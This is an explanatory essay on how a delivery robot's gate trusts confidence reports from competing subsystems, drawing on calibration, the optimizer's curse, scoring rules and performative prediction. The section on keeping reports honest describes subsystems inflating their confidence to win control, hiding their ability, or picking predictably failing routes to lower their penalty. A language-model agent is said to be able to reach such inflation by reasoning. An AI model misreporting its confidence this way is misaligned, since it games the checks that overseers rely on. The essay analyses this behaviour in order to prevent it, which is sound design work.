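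In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane argued that the theorem is less troubling than it looks because coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even ones is also coherent. No finite run of forecasts strictly contradicts a claim about the infinite future, so Kadane saw nothing unreasonable in expecting to be calibrated eventually. But a gate has to decide after only a hundred stretches.

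Dawid thought the result was harmless for a constructed system that people use only tentatively, since they can modify or discard it when its forecasts don't match what happens. (A similar argument supports letting people correct a highly confident agent.) The designer can therefore use logged outcomes to rescale the planner's forecasts, even though a coherent planner's own probabilities would give no reason to. Dawid admits that the revised forecasts are not guaranteed to be better, so the designer needs to test them on new cases.

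He also wondered whether some coherent forecaster could correct itself so well that it would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible. Imagine that nature sees each forecast $x$ and then makes the event happen with probability

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

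No value of $x$ satisfies $f(x) = x$, so the observed frequency always settles on a different number from the one the forecaster repeats. When it forecasts 90%, the event happens 10% of the time. People can react to forecasts in this way, although weather doesn't. Thieves who learn that the robot skips its checks when it is confident could set traps on its most familiar streets. Oakes's proof no longer applies if the forecaster adds a random element to each forecast, because the outcome then can't depend on the exact number. That restores calibration, but calibration alone does not make the forecasts useful to a gate.

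### Where the checking can stop

If the planner's confidence needs an outside check, then that check needs one too. An assessor that approves the planner's routes can be more or less reliable, and so can any record of the assessor's performance. Lasonen-Aarnio found the same regress in rankings of rules.

The gate doesn't need an endless series of confidence estimates, each checking the last, because it only has to determine whether the planner's reliability is above the threshold. Suppose the planner's record shows 97% reliability, but there is a 10% chance that the record no longer applies, in which case its reliability is 70%. The expected reliability is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 94%, which is still above a threshold of 0.90. It would fall below the threshold only if the chance of an outdated record exceeded about 26%. The decision is the same whether that chance is 10% or 15%,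 so the gate can ignore uncertainty that small. It still needs a rough estimate of the chance, and another self-report would be a poor basis for one.

Outcome data are the most direct way to stop the regress, because they compare an estimate with what happened rather than with another estimate, but they are slow to collect. A controller with a true success rate below 98% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 149 stretches in a row without a failure. A clean run of that length is therefore reasonable evidence that a controller meets a 98% threshold for driving outside a school. But nobody should collect that evidence by letting an untested robot drive among children, and a clean run on empty paths would not show how often the controller succeeds around children.

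An independent assessor can help when outcomes are scarce. Suppose the planner and a laser scanner each judge whether a passage is clear, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If clear and blocked passages are equally common, the two agree about 90% of the time, and their shared answer is right 99.7% of the time. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the gate should not side with the planner merely because the planner is usually in control. White raises the same worry about people. If they treat themselves and others as thermometers, it seems that nobody can reasonably trust her own convictions over someone else's without a prior reason to think she is more likely to be right, although he later suggests that this predicament may not be as bad as it looks. For the robot, the two 95% figures and the claim that the errors are independent still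 need evidence, so an assessor shifts the regress to claims that may be easier to get data on.

A third option is to replace the hard question with one simple enough for people to check completely. The gate can calculate whether the robot could stop before the nearest obstacle, instead of estimating whether a route is safe. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, the robot travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, or 1.05 metres in total. An engineer can verify every line of that calculation and test the brakes separately. The result still depends on assumptions. On wet pavement with half the braking power, the distance grows to 1.8 metres. The check also covers only collisions with obstacles that the robot detects, not other failures such as getting lost. The pilot could use a similar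 check if someone on the ground, who wasn't short of oxygen, had written down the minimum fuel for each point on the route. She would then only have to compare her remaining fuel with the written minimum.

In practice, a gate will need a mixture of these. The simple check can limit the damage from rare errors, outcome data can support the estimates for common cases, and an assessor can cover some of the cases in between. Before relying on a confidence estimate, the designer should put it through these tests:

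- Something other than the subsystem, and preferably other than its sensors, must decide which past cases count as successes.
- The estimate must be calibrated within each group where the stakes or the success rates differ, with enough cases in each group to tell.
- It must also hold up on test sets that someone else has chosen by a rule fixed beforehand, such as all stretches that follow a failure.
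- The estimate must fall when there is evidence that the subsystem is impaired, even if the subsystem's own answer stays the same.
- The designer must state in advance what would make the gate stop trusting it. For a claimed reliability of 97%, the rule could be five failures in any block of 50 stretches. If the claim is true, a given block has only about a 2% chance of triggering the rule, but if reliability has fallen to 70%, the next block will almost certainly do so.

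## Choosing among several confident subsystems

When several subsystems propose to act, the simplest gate gives control to whichever reports the highest confidence. This gets riskier as subsystems are added, because the highest reported confidence is often the one with the largest error.

### Why the winner's report is too high

Suppose five subsystems each succeed 60% of the time, and their confidence reports are normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points and independent errors. The threshold for acting is 70%, so none of them should act. A single subsystem has a 16% chance of clearing the threshold by luck, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The highest of the five reports averages 72%, but the subsystem behind it still succeeds only 60% of the time. Checking the subsystems in turn and stopping at the first one that clears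 the threshold doesn't help, because the chance that one of them does is still 58%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that analysts who take uncertain value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed.

The disappointment depends on how much the alternatives differ in true value. With three equally good alternatives, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixes a simulation error that had made the original paper give 0.22 for the middle case. The curse is worst when it hardly matters which subsystem wins. But a gate also has to decide whether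 the winner should act at all, and an inflated report makes that decision worse.

Even with a single subsystem, the reports that pass a threshold can be too high on average, because the threshold filters out the low ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for programs that test changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. If a change is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, the measurements that make it look helpful are too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. In the example above, a single subsystem's reports average 75% when they clear the 0.70 threshold.

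### When selection does no harm

Each report in that example is right on average but not calibrated, because a subsystem succeeds in only 60% of the cases where it reports 75%. The optimizer's curse affects reports that scatter around the truth in this way. If each subsystem's reports are calibrated and the subsystems are independent, the winner's report is calibrated too, however many compete.

To see why, let $R_i$ be subsystem $i$'s report, and let $S_i$ be 1 if it would succeed and 0 if it would fail. Calibration means that $P(S_i = 1 \mid R_i) = R_i$. If the subsystems are independent, the other reports contain no information about whether subsystem $i$ will succeed, so

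$$P(S_i = 1 \mid R_1, \dots, R_n) = P(S_i = 1 \mid R_i) = R_i$$

The gate picks the winner using only the reports, so knowing that subsystem $i$ won doesn't change the chance of success given by its own report. For example, if five independent, calibrated subsystems each report 50% half the time and 90% the other half, the highest report is 90% in 97% of cases. In those cases, the winner succeeds 90% of the time.

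### Shrinking the reports

Noisy reports can be made calibrated by moving each one towards the average. Let $m$ be the average true success rate, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true rates across cases, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate for a report $r$ is

$$\hat{p} = m + h\,(r - m), \qquad h = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

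The factor $h$ is the share of the variation in the reports that reflects real differences. In the first example the true rates don't vary, so $h$ is 0, every report becomes 60%, and no subsystem passes the gate. If the true rates also had a standard deviation of 10 points, $h$ would be one half, and a report of 80% would become 70%. The highest of five reports would average 76% and shrink to 68%, which is how often that subsystem would succeed.

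This is a form of the remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend. In the passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, they start with a prior distribution over the true values, update it on the estimates, and rank the alternatives by the resulting averages. A designer can estimate $m$ and $\tau$ from the gate's log. But if the log covers only a dry summer, the correction will pull reports made in rain towards a success rate that no longer applies.

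If all reports are equally noisy and share the same average, shrinkage doesn't change which subsystem has the highest estimate, only whether that estimate clears the threshold. If some reports are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which estimate is highest. Suppose the delivery robot's skills succeed 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A new skill has an estimate of 90% from about ten practice runs, so its noise is about 10 points. The planner has an estimate of 85% from about 300 runs, so its noise is about 2 points. The new skill's estimate shrinks to 82% and the planner's to 84%, so the planner should control the robot.

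The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, shows that choosing the best option and estimating how good the chosen option is call for different corrections. A gate with a threshold has to do both, because it picks a subsystem and then judges whether that subsystem is good enough to act.

### Calibrated subsystems that share a cause

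Two subsystems on the same robot are rarely independent, because the same weather affects both. In the next example, it rains on half the stretches. The habit controller cannot detect rain and always reports 80% confidence, while the planner has a rain sensor.

| Weather | Habit controller: report / success | Planner: report / success | Gate's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 80% / 95% | 90% / 90% | Planner |
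| Rain | 80% / 65% | 70% / 70% | Habit controller |

Both are perfectly calibrated, since the habit controller succeeds on 80% of all stretches. Yet the gate picks the worse subsystem in both kinds of weather. It succeeds 77.5% of the time, whereas either subsystem alone would succeed 80% of the time and the opposite choices would succeed 82.5% of the time. Shrinkage can't fix this, because each report is already correct on average for its own subsystem. The gate has to use the planner's report as evidence about the habit controller too. In the log, the habit controller succeeds only 65% of the time when the planner reports 70%.

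Selection can also steer a gate towards cases that its log hardly covers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities, with outcomes constructed so that no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one. Models that were accurate and calibrated on past assignments still predicted gains of around 60%. In a simpler example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with its size, then drops to zero at the very top of the range. A straight line fits nearly all the data, so a program that relies on the line chooses the largest treatment because its predicted benefit is highest, even though its real benefit is zero.

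Testing the models on separate data did not solve the problem. Where feasible, Bastani and colleagues prefer to test a new rule on past decisions that were made at random, counting only the cases where the random decision matches the one the rule would make. The delivery robot could collect such decisions on empty paths by sometimes choosing at random between two subsystems that both clear the threshold. A new gate could then be tested on the roughly half of those choices that match its own.

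### Scores on different scales

Choosing the subsystem that reports the highest confidence is unreliable if each one uses its own scale. In bug-fixing tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was far more confident than GPT-5.2-Codex before starting work but succeeded less often, so a gate that compared their reports would send nearly every bug to the weaker model. Rescaling each model's reports using its own log of past results would remove most of this distortion.

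Sometimes a confidence score measures how consistently a subsystem acts, not how often it succeeds. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight small networks on Acrobot, a simulated task where a two-part arm must swing up to a target height. Liu turned each network's behaviour into rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". A rule's confidence was the share of times the network had taken that action in that situation, so if a network always made the same mistake in a situation, the rule for that mistake would have a confidence of 100%.

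A gate that followed the most confident rule scored −443 on average, where −500 means that the arm never reached the target. Choosing at random among the rules for the current situation scored −187. These rules recorded actions that the networks had sampled at random during training, but in deployment each network always took its preferred action. When Liu rebuilt the rules from preferred actions, following the most confident rule did better than choosing at random, scoring −142 against −234.

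These results come from one author's unreviewed preprint and two small tasks. On the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, rebuilding the rules made the score slightly worse. The Acrobot result is still a useful warning, because without trying random choice, a designer would not have noticed that ranking by confidence hurt performance.

One way to get a common scale is to have a single model score every subsystem's predicted result. *Composing Diverse Policies for Temporally Extended Tasks* (Angelov, Hristov et al., 2019) did this for a robot that assembled gears using both scripted movements and a neural network. For each controller, a model predicted where its actions would lead. A shared network, trained on human demonstrations, then estimated how close that result was to the finished task, and the gate chose the controller with the best estimate. With this method, a controller whose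 predictions are too optimistic scores better than it should.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, instead give each controller its own estimator and train all the estimators on the same definition of success. Their humanoid robot has up to four controllers, which no longer change. For each controller $k$, one network estimates the probability $F_k$ that the robot gets through the next second without a fall or other failure. Another is used to calculate the probability $C_k$ that, if so, it ends up close enough to its target. The gate compares the *energies*

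$$E_k = -\log F_k - \log C_k$$

and prefers the lowest, which is the same as preferring the highest $F_k C_k$. A controller with $F = 0.98$ and $C = 0.80$ has a joint probability of 0.78, so it loses to one with 0.90 for both, whose joint probability is 0.81.

With the energy-based gate, designers can add a controller by training only its own estimators, which takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A learned mixture-of-experts gate has to be retrained whenever the set of controllers changes. In simulated standing tasks with four controllers, the energy-based gate had a lower tracking error than the learned gate (0.420 versus 0.461), but the robot survived slightly less often (97.7% versus 98.3% of the time).

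The gate normally considers only controllers whose $F_k$ is at least 0.9, and this threshold mattered more than the exact ranking. Without it, survival after a hard push fell from 96% to 83% when the robot was walking and from 95% to 66% when it was standing.

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from imperfect scores. If every estimated energy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one and the gate finds the lowest estimate, the chosen option's probability of success is at least $e^{-2\varepsilon}$ times the best available. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chosen option is at least 82% as likely to succeed as the best one. The exponent contains $2\varepsilon$ because the chosen option may look better than it is by $\varepsilon$ while the best option looks worse by the same amount. The bound is reliable only if the value of $\varepsilon$ is, and they acknowledge that the estimates may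 be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Their measured comparisons come from simulation, apart from a preliminary test with five gentle pushes per method on a real robot.

### Picking, blending and caution

A gate can also blend the proposed actions instead of picking one, but a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot is one metre from a cycle path that is two metres wide, and a cyclist will arrive in 2.5 seconds. The habit controller proposes waiting. The planner proposes crossing at 1.5 metres per second, which would take the robot 3.75 metres in that time, past the far side of the path. Averaging the two speeds gives 0.75 metres per second, which would take the robot 1.9 metres and leave it in the middle of the path when the cyclist arrives.

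Blending two good actions is safe when every action between them is also good. If steering 10 degrees left and steering 14 degrees left both clear a post, so does steering 12 degrees left, and averaging then cancels some of each controller's error. When a bad action lies between the good ones, the gate has to pick one of the good actions instead of averaging them.

Another option is to average the subsystems' scores for each available action and take the action with the highest average. This avoids a compromise between actions, such as half speed. Liu tried it with the eight networks. On the pole-balancing task, the combined networks reached the maximum score of 500, while individual networks averaged 331. On Acrobot, the combined networks scored −500, as did every network on its own, so averaging did not correct their shared failure.

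A cautious gate might take several assessors' estimates of one subsystem's reliability and use the lowest. In the following comparison, the planner's true reliability is 93% on half the stretches and 87% on the rest. At the usual stakes and a threshold of 0.90, letting the planner drive gains 3 on the 93% stretches and loses 3 on the others. Each assessor's estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

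| Estimate used | Cleared at 93% | Cleared at 87% | Average gain per stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One assessor | 84% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Lowest of three | 60% | 0.4% | 0.9 |
| Average of three | 96% | 4% | 1.4 |

Using the lowest estimate prevents almost all bad clearances, but it also blocks so many good ones that relying on a single assessor works better. Averaging the estimates works better than either because it reduces noise without biasing the estimate up or down.

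That changes if one assessor has evidence that the others lack. If only the laser scanner can detect a glass door, averaging its warning with two confident camera-based estimates would hide it, so the gate should use the lowest number. Caution also makes sense where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues mention "pessimistic" learning methods, which keep a new decision rule close to the cases the data cover.

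### A margin before control changes hands

When two subsystems are about equally good, small errors in their scores can make control switch back and forth. Suppose a gate compares the habit controller and the planner ten times a second. Both have a reliability of 93%, and each new estimate has independent noise of one percentage point. Each comparison is equally likely to favor either controller, so control switches about five times a second. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the robot may go more or less straight into it, as if the gate had blended their actions.

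The usual solution is to switch subsystems only when another's score is higher by a set margin. With a margin of three points, control in this example changes about once every six seconds. However, the gate sometimes stays with a subsystem that really is up to three points worse. At the usual stakes, where success and failure differ by 100, this loses up to 3 per stretch.

A gate can reduce this loss by adding up evidence over time, so that random errors in both directions mostly cancel. Ye and colleagues' gate keeps a running total of how much lower each challenger's energy is than that of the controller in charge, with a minimum of zero. It makes 50 comparisons a second and switches to a challenger when its total exceeds 40. A steady advantage of 0.8 therefore takes about one second to trigger a switch, and an advantage of 4 takes about a fifth of a second.

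Removing this rule raised the number of switches per twenty-second episode from 1.85 to 31.34. Tracking error hardly changed, and survival after a push fell slightly during walking and rose slightly during standing. The extra switching did little measurable harm in that simulation, though the measures did not include motor wear.

A margin is dangerous when the subsystem in charge is failing, because it delays the switch to another. Ye and colleagues therefore suspend the margin if the current controller's estimated chance of avoiding failure stays below 0.9 for three comparisons in a row (60 milliseconds). The gate then switches without waiting for the total to build up. The delivery robot needs the same exception, so its margin should apply only between subsystems that both clear the threshold.

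### Routers and cascades

Companies that use several language models face the same choice for every request. A *router* reads the request and sends it to one model. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes the request to a more expensive one if confidence in the first model's answer is too low.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request and answers 70% correctly, while the expensive one costs 10 cents and answers 90% correctly. The cascade accepts the cheap model's answer on 60% of requests, and 95% of those answers are correct. The expensive model answers 80% of the remaining, harder requests correctly. The cascade therefore answers 89% correctly at an average cost of 5 cents, which is half the cost of using the expensive model alone and one percentage point less accurate. If the confidence scores carried no information, the same cascade would answer only 78% correctly.

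Passing a request to a more expensive model is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to justify the cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents and the call costs 10 cents. Raising the chance of success from 30% to 80% is worth 25 cents, which justifies the call, but raising it from 30% to 35% is worth only 2.5 cents. A cascade based only on the cheap model's confidence will waste money on questions that neither model can answer.

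Routers that rely on the models' own confidence estimates are also affected by differences in how the models scale them. In the 2025 experiments by Barkan and colleagues, the less capable Claude models were more overconfident on short programming tasks, so comparing stated confidence would unduly favor them. Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is not a safe substitute for comparing confidence.

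*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured how selecting the highest-scoring of several language model answers affects the accuracy of confidence scores. A verifier model scored each answer. Of the individual answers it gave 80–90% confidence, 92% were correct. When the highest-scoring of 32 candidates was selected, only 78% of answers in that range were correct. With 16 candidates, selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier, even after the usual calibration on individual answers. The overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

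Independent, calibrated reports would not behave this way, but 32 answers to one question are not independent. If the question is too hard for the model, they may all be wrong, and the verifier could give any of them a high score by mistake. If it gives 5% of wrong answers more than 80% confidence, and its errors are otherwise unrelated, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 gets such a score.

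*StartLux-Decision* reduces the gap by calibrating on the complete system's answers, without retraining any of the models. For the delivery robot, this means checking the accuracy of the habit controller's 95% confidence reports separately on the stretches where it was chosen over the planner. The designer has to repeat the check after adding a subsystem or changing a threshold, because either can change which reports are selected. The correction can also fail if a subsystem benefits from being chosen, because it may learn to inflate its confidence by more than the correction removes.

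## Keeping confidence reports honest when confidence wins control

If a subsystem can earn reward by acting, training can teach it to inflate its confidence. Suppose the delivery robot's habit controller earns one point for every stretch it completes and nothing when another subsystem drives. At some roadworks, its true chance of success is 60%, and the gate's threshold is 70%. Half of its confidence reports are 65% and half are 75%. A 65% report earns nothing because the gate blocks the controller, while a 75% report earns 0.6 points on average. Reinforcement learning makes an output more frequent when reward follows it, so the reports drift upwards until nearly all of them exceed the threshold.

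This can happen even if the controller has no goal and no model of the gate. A language model agent that can work out how the gate operates might arrive at the same inflated number by reasoning, and it could adjust to a new threshold at once instead of after thousands of trips. In both cases, incentives cause the distortion. Random error in honest reports also makes the winner's report too high on average, but this is easier to correct because the gate can shrink the reports without causing them to rise again. If the designer shrinks reports that training has inflated, further training inflates them more.

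Parts of an agent can be rewarded for acting without anyone intending it. A company that charges per request for its language model earns more when a customer's router picks that model, and a developer who keeps whichever version of a skill completes the most stretches also favours versions that overstate their confidence.

### Paying for accuracy

A *scoring rule* sets a payment or penalty based on the forecast and what happens. It is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report worsens it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that always paying an expert $5 is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

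The Brier score is strictly proper. If a subsystem reports $q$ and its true chance of success is $p$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$. The expected penalty is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The reported confidence $q$ affects only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q$ equals the true chance $p$ and positive otherwise. If the true chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 70% and 0.40 for a report of 100%.

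Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters because the plain distance would reward exaggeration. If the true chance of success were 60%, an honest report would have an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 100% only 0.40, so training would push the report to 100% whenever the true chance was above 50%.

However, the Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. Claiming 70% confidence instead of 60% adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, which a modest reward for acting can easily outweigh.

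### When only the acting subsystem pays

Suppose a subsystem gains $b$ whenever it acts, but loses $w$ times its squared error. If the gate blocks it, it gains and loses nothing. The threshold is again 70%.

A subsystem with a true 60% chance of success gets zero for an honest report. If it reports 70%, it gets $b - 0.25w$ on average, so it gains by overclaiming whenever $b$ exceeds $0.25w$. A subsystem with a true 80% chance gets $b - 0.16w$ on average for an honest report. If $b$ is below $0.16w$, it does better by giving up control with a report under 70%, which understates its ability.

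| True chance | Cheapest report that clears the gate | Expected penalty | Gain of 0.10w | Gain of 0.21w | Gain of 0.30w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 0.25w | stays out | stays out | overclaims |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16w | hides its ability | acts | acts |
| 95% | 95% | 0.05w | acts | acts | acts |

The middle gain gives the right result in every row, and it does so for every other true chance too. For a threshold $t$ of at least one half, the designer has to set

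$$b = w\,t(1-t)$$

A subsystem whose true chance is exactly $t$ then breaks even, one below $t$ loses by reporting $t$, and one above $t$ does best by reporting its true chance. All reports below the threshold earn zero, so they show only that the subsystem should not act.

This balance is fragile because the gain has to change with the threshold. The right gain is $0.16w$ on an empty path, where the threshold is 0.80, but about $0.02w$ outside a school, where the threshold is 0.98. If the designer forgets to lower the gain outside the school, every subsystem whose true chance is above about 83% benefits from claiming 98%.

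Another option is to score every forecast, whether or not the subsystem acts. A subsystem then has no reason to hide its ability, since staying out no longer avoids the penalty. But overclaiming adds less to the penalty, because an honest report is penalized too. The subsystem with a 60% chance now loses only an extra $0.01w$ by claiming 70%. Any subsystem whose true chance is less than $\sqrt{b/w}$ below the threshold gains by overclaiming. Narrowing that band to one percentage point requires $w$ to be 10,000 times $b$.

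It is better to remove the subsystem's gain from acting. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. An ordinary scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's *compensation rule* pays a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, which restores the incentive to report honestly. In the gate, this means subtracting $b$ each time the subsystem acts.

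The designer has to know $b$ to subtract it, but Boutilier shows that a small error does little harm. With the Brier score, an error of $\delta$ in $b$ leaves a reason to misreport only when confidence is within $\sqrt{\delta/w}$ of the threshold. If $w$ is 100 and the error is 0.25, that distance is five percentage points. At the robot's usual stakes, a wrong decision that close to the threshold loses at most 5.

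The mayor in Boutilier's example finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, but the gate receives only the outcome of the option it picks.

### Forecasts that decide which outcome the gate sees

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonest forecasts when those forecasts determine which action is taken. Suppose the planner forecasts the chance of success on two routes, and the gate takes the route with the higher forecast and applies the Brier penalty to that forecast. Route A succeeds 60% of the time, and route B always fails. If the planner is honest, the robot takes A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the planner reports 0% for A and 1% for B, the robot takes B and fails, and the penalty is 0.0001. Although the Brier score is strictly proper, the planner gets a lower penalty by sending the robot down the route that always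 fails, because the outcome there is easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues prove that a gate can make honest reports about every option strictly optimal only if it takes each option with a nonzero probability. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be much use. A forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that the gate never takes. The gate must also divide each score by the probability with which it took that option. If it takes route A 99% of the time and route B 1% of the time, a score on route B is multiplied by 100. The expected total is then the same as if the gate had tested both routes, so the planner can't improve it by changing which route the robot takes. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded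 and the ones less likely to be graded carry more weight.

In theory, any probability above zero of trying an option is enough. In practice, even a tiny one can cause large losses if the option is dangerous. Suppose squeezing past a parked van on the fast road gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, its expected value is −495, so taking it 1% of the time loses about 5 per decision. At 0.1% the loss is only about 0.5, but a fleet that meets 10,000 such vans a day would send ten robots onto the road each day, and about five of them would fail. Each score from these trials would also be weighted by a factor of 1,000, so training would need roughly a thousand times as many cases to average out the noise.

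No responsible operator would take bad options at random, and Chen and colleagues themselves note that a promise to do so may not be credible. A forecaster that doesn't believe the promise has no reason to be honest about those options. Randomising is therefore reasonable only when every option is tolerable.

A gate can avoid randomising if it asks for less. Instead of a forecast for every option, it can ask for one recommendation and a forecast of how that option will turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, characterise the payments that make both parts honest. All of them amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project, with each share paying in proportion to the value that the decision-maker gets. One simple version, for options with positive expected value, pays

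$$m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

where $m$ is the expected value that the expert reports and $y$ is the value that results. The expert in effect buys $m$ shares for a total of $m^2/2$. If the planner's best route has an expected value of 5, an honest report earns 12.5 on average, while a report of 7 earns 10.5. A route with a value of 3 can earn at most 4.5, so recommending the better route pays more.

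Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that paying the planner a share can give it a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the action it recommends, but not the probabilities behind it. If every stretch ends in either a gain of 10 or a loss of 90, an expected value of 5 implies a 95% chance of success. This limit matters for safety when failures range from a scuffed wheel to an injured child, because many different mixtures of outcomes then have the same expected value, and the planner has no strict incentive to reveal the chance of an injury. A separate reward for reporting that chance accurately would bring back the preference for predictable options.

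They also extend the result to several experts and conclude that, in general, experts must not profit from the project's failure. The planner should therefore not earn a bonus when the habit controller crashes, even if the planner had given that controller a low chance of success.

The simplest way to apply this idea to a gate is to give each subsystem a share in the value of the whole stretch, regardless of which one is in control. At the usual stakes, a controller with a 60% chance of success then loses its share of an average loss of 30 if it takes control, and loses nothing if the robot stops, so it no longer gains by overstating its confidence. The drawback is weaker feedback for learning, since a controller's reward now depends partly on what the other subsystems do.

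### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A confidence report can also affect whether the subsystem succeeds. For example, the remote operator may watch a robot less closely when it reports high confidence. Most work on scoring rules assumes that reports have no such influence, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, citing a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly.

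Suppose that when a subsystem reports confidence $q$, its true chance of success becomes $1 - 0.2q$. Then only a report of 83.3% matches the chance of success it produces. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a *fixed point* and use it as their standard of honesty. But the report with the lowest expected Brier penalty is 78.6%, which produces an 84.3% chance of success. Underclaiming gets the operator to watch more closely, which makes the outcome easier to predict. With a threshold of 80%, the gate would block a subsystem that should have passed.

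The problem is worse when several reports would each come true if made. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Their formula has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, meaning that each of these forecasts would make a run exactly as likely as it states. A designer might prefer the 10% forecast because it keeps the bank fairly safe, but a forecaster trained perfectly on the Brier score would report 100%. That report makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, whereas no report in the safer range gets the penalty below about 0.078.

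Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations. For forecasts with two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, which is one reason to have a gate use only forecasts of success or failure. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that prevents it in a model with audits.

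How a designer trains the forecaster may matter more than the rule. Some methods treat logged outcomes as given and never reward a report for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly refitting forecasts this way brings them to or near fixed points. In the operator example, a report of 90% leads to success 82% of the time, a report of 82% leads to success 83.6% of the time, and further rounds settle at 83.3%. Rescaling confidence to fit logged outcomes is therefore safer than rewarding the subsystem for the score its report eventually receives.

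A designer can also ask for a forecast under each possible response, such as "if the operator watches" and "if she doesn't". *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this removes the forecast's influence on the outcome of a given response, but the forecaster can still influence which response the operator chooses, so the difficulty that Othman and Sandholm found returns.

### Subsystems that bid for control

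Some designs make a part give up credit to win control. In the 1980s, John Holland proposed the *bucket brigade* for systems made of many simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. The rules that fit the current situation bid a fixed fraction of their strength, and a winning rule transfers its bid to the rules that acted just before it. The rule that acts last receives the reward from outside, so over many runs the reward passes back to the earlier rules that made it possible.

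A rule that overbids in this scheme loses strength. For example, a rule with a strength of 200 that bids 10% gives up 20 each time it acts. If it receives only 12 on average, its strength falls until it reaches 120, where its bid equals what it receives. In Alexander's account of willpower, by contrast, bidding takes nothing from the bidder.

However, a rule's bid converges on its average income, which can be high even if the rule fails in some cases. Suppose dry pavement and ice are equally common, "drive on" earns 1,000 on dry pavement and 0 on ice, and "stop on ice" reliably earns 300. "Drive on" earns 500 on average, so it outbids "stop on ice" on icy roads, even though stopping would earn more there.

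Stewart Wilson's XCS (1995) deals with this by basing each rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its payoff, instead of on the payoff itself. Fitness decides whether the system copies or deletes the rule. "Drive on" predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time, so it tends to get deleted. A narrower rule that predicts 0 for driving on ice survives because it is perfectly accurate, even though its payoff is always 0. To choose an action, XCS averages the rules' payoff predictions for each action, giving fitter rules more weight. A rule therefore gains nothing by predicting a high payoff that doesn't arrive. A confidence gate can copy this by basing a subsystem's influence on the accuracy of its past reports and never on how often it has acted.

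Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, worked more like a market. Its agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner of that right, keeps any reward it earns, and then sells the right to the next agent. Agents that run out of money are removed.

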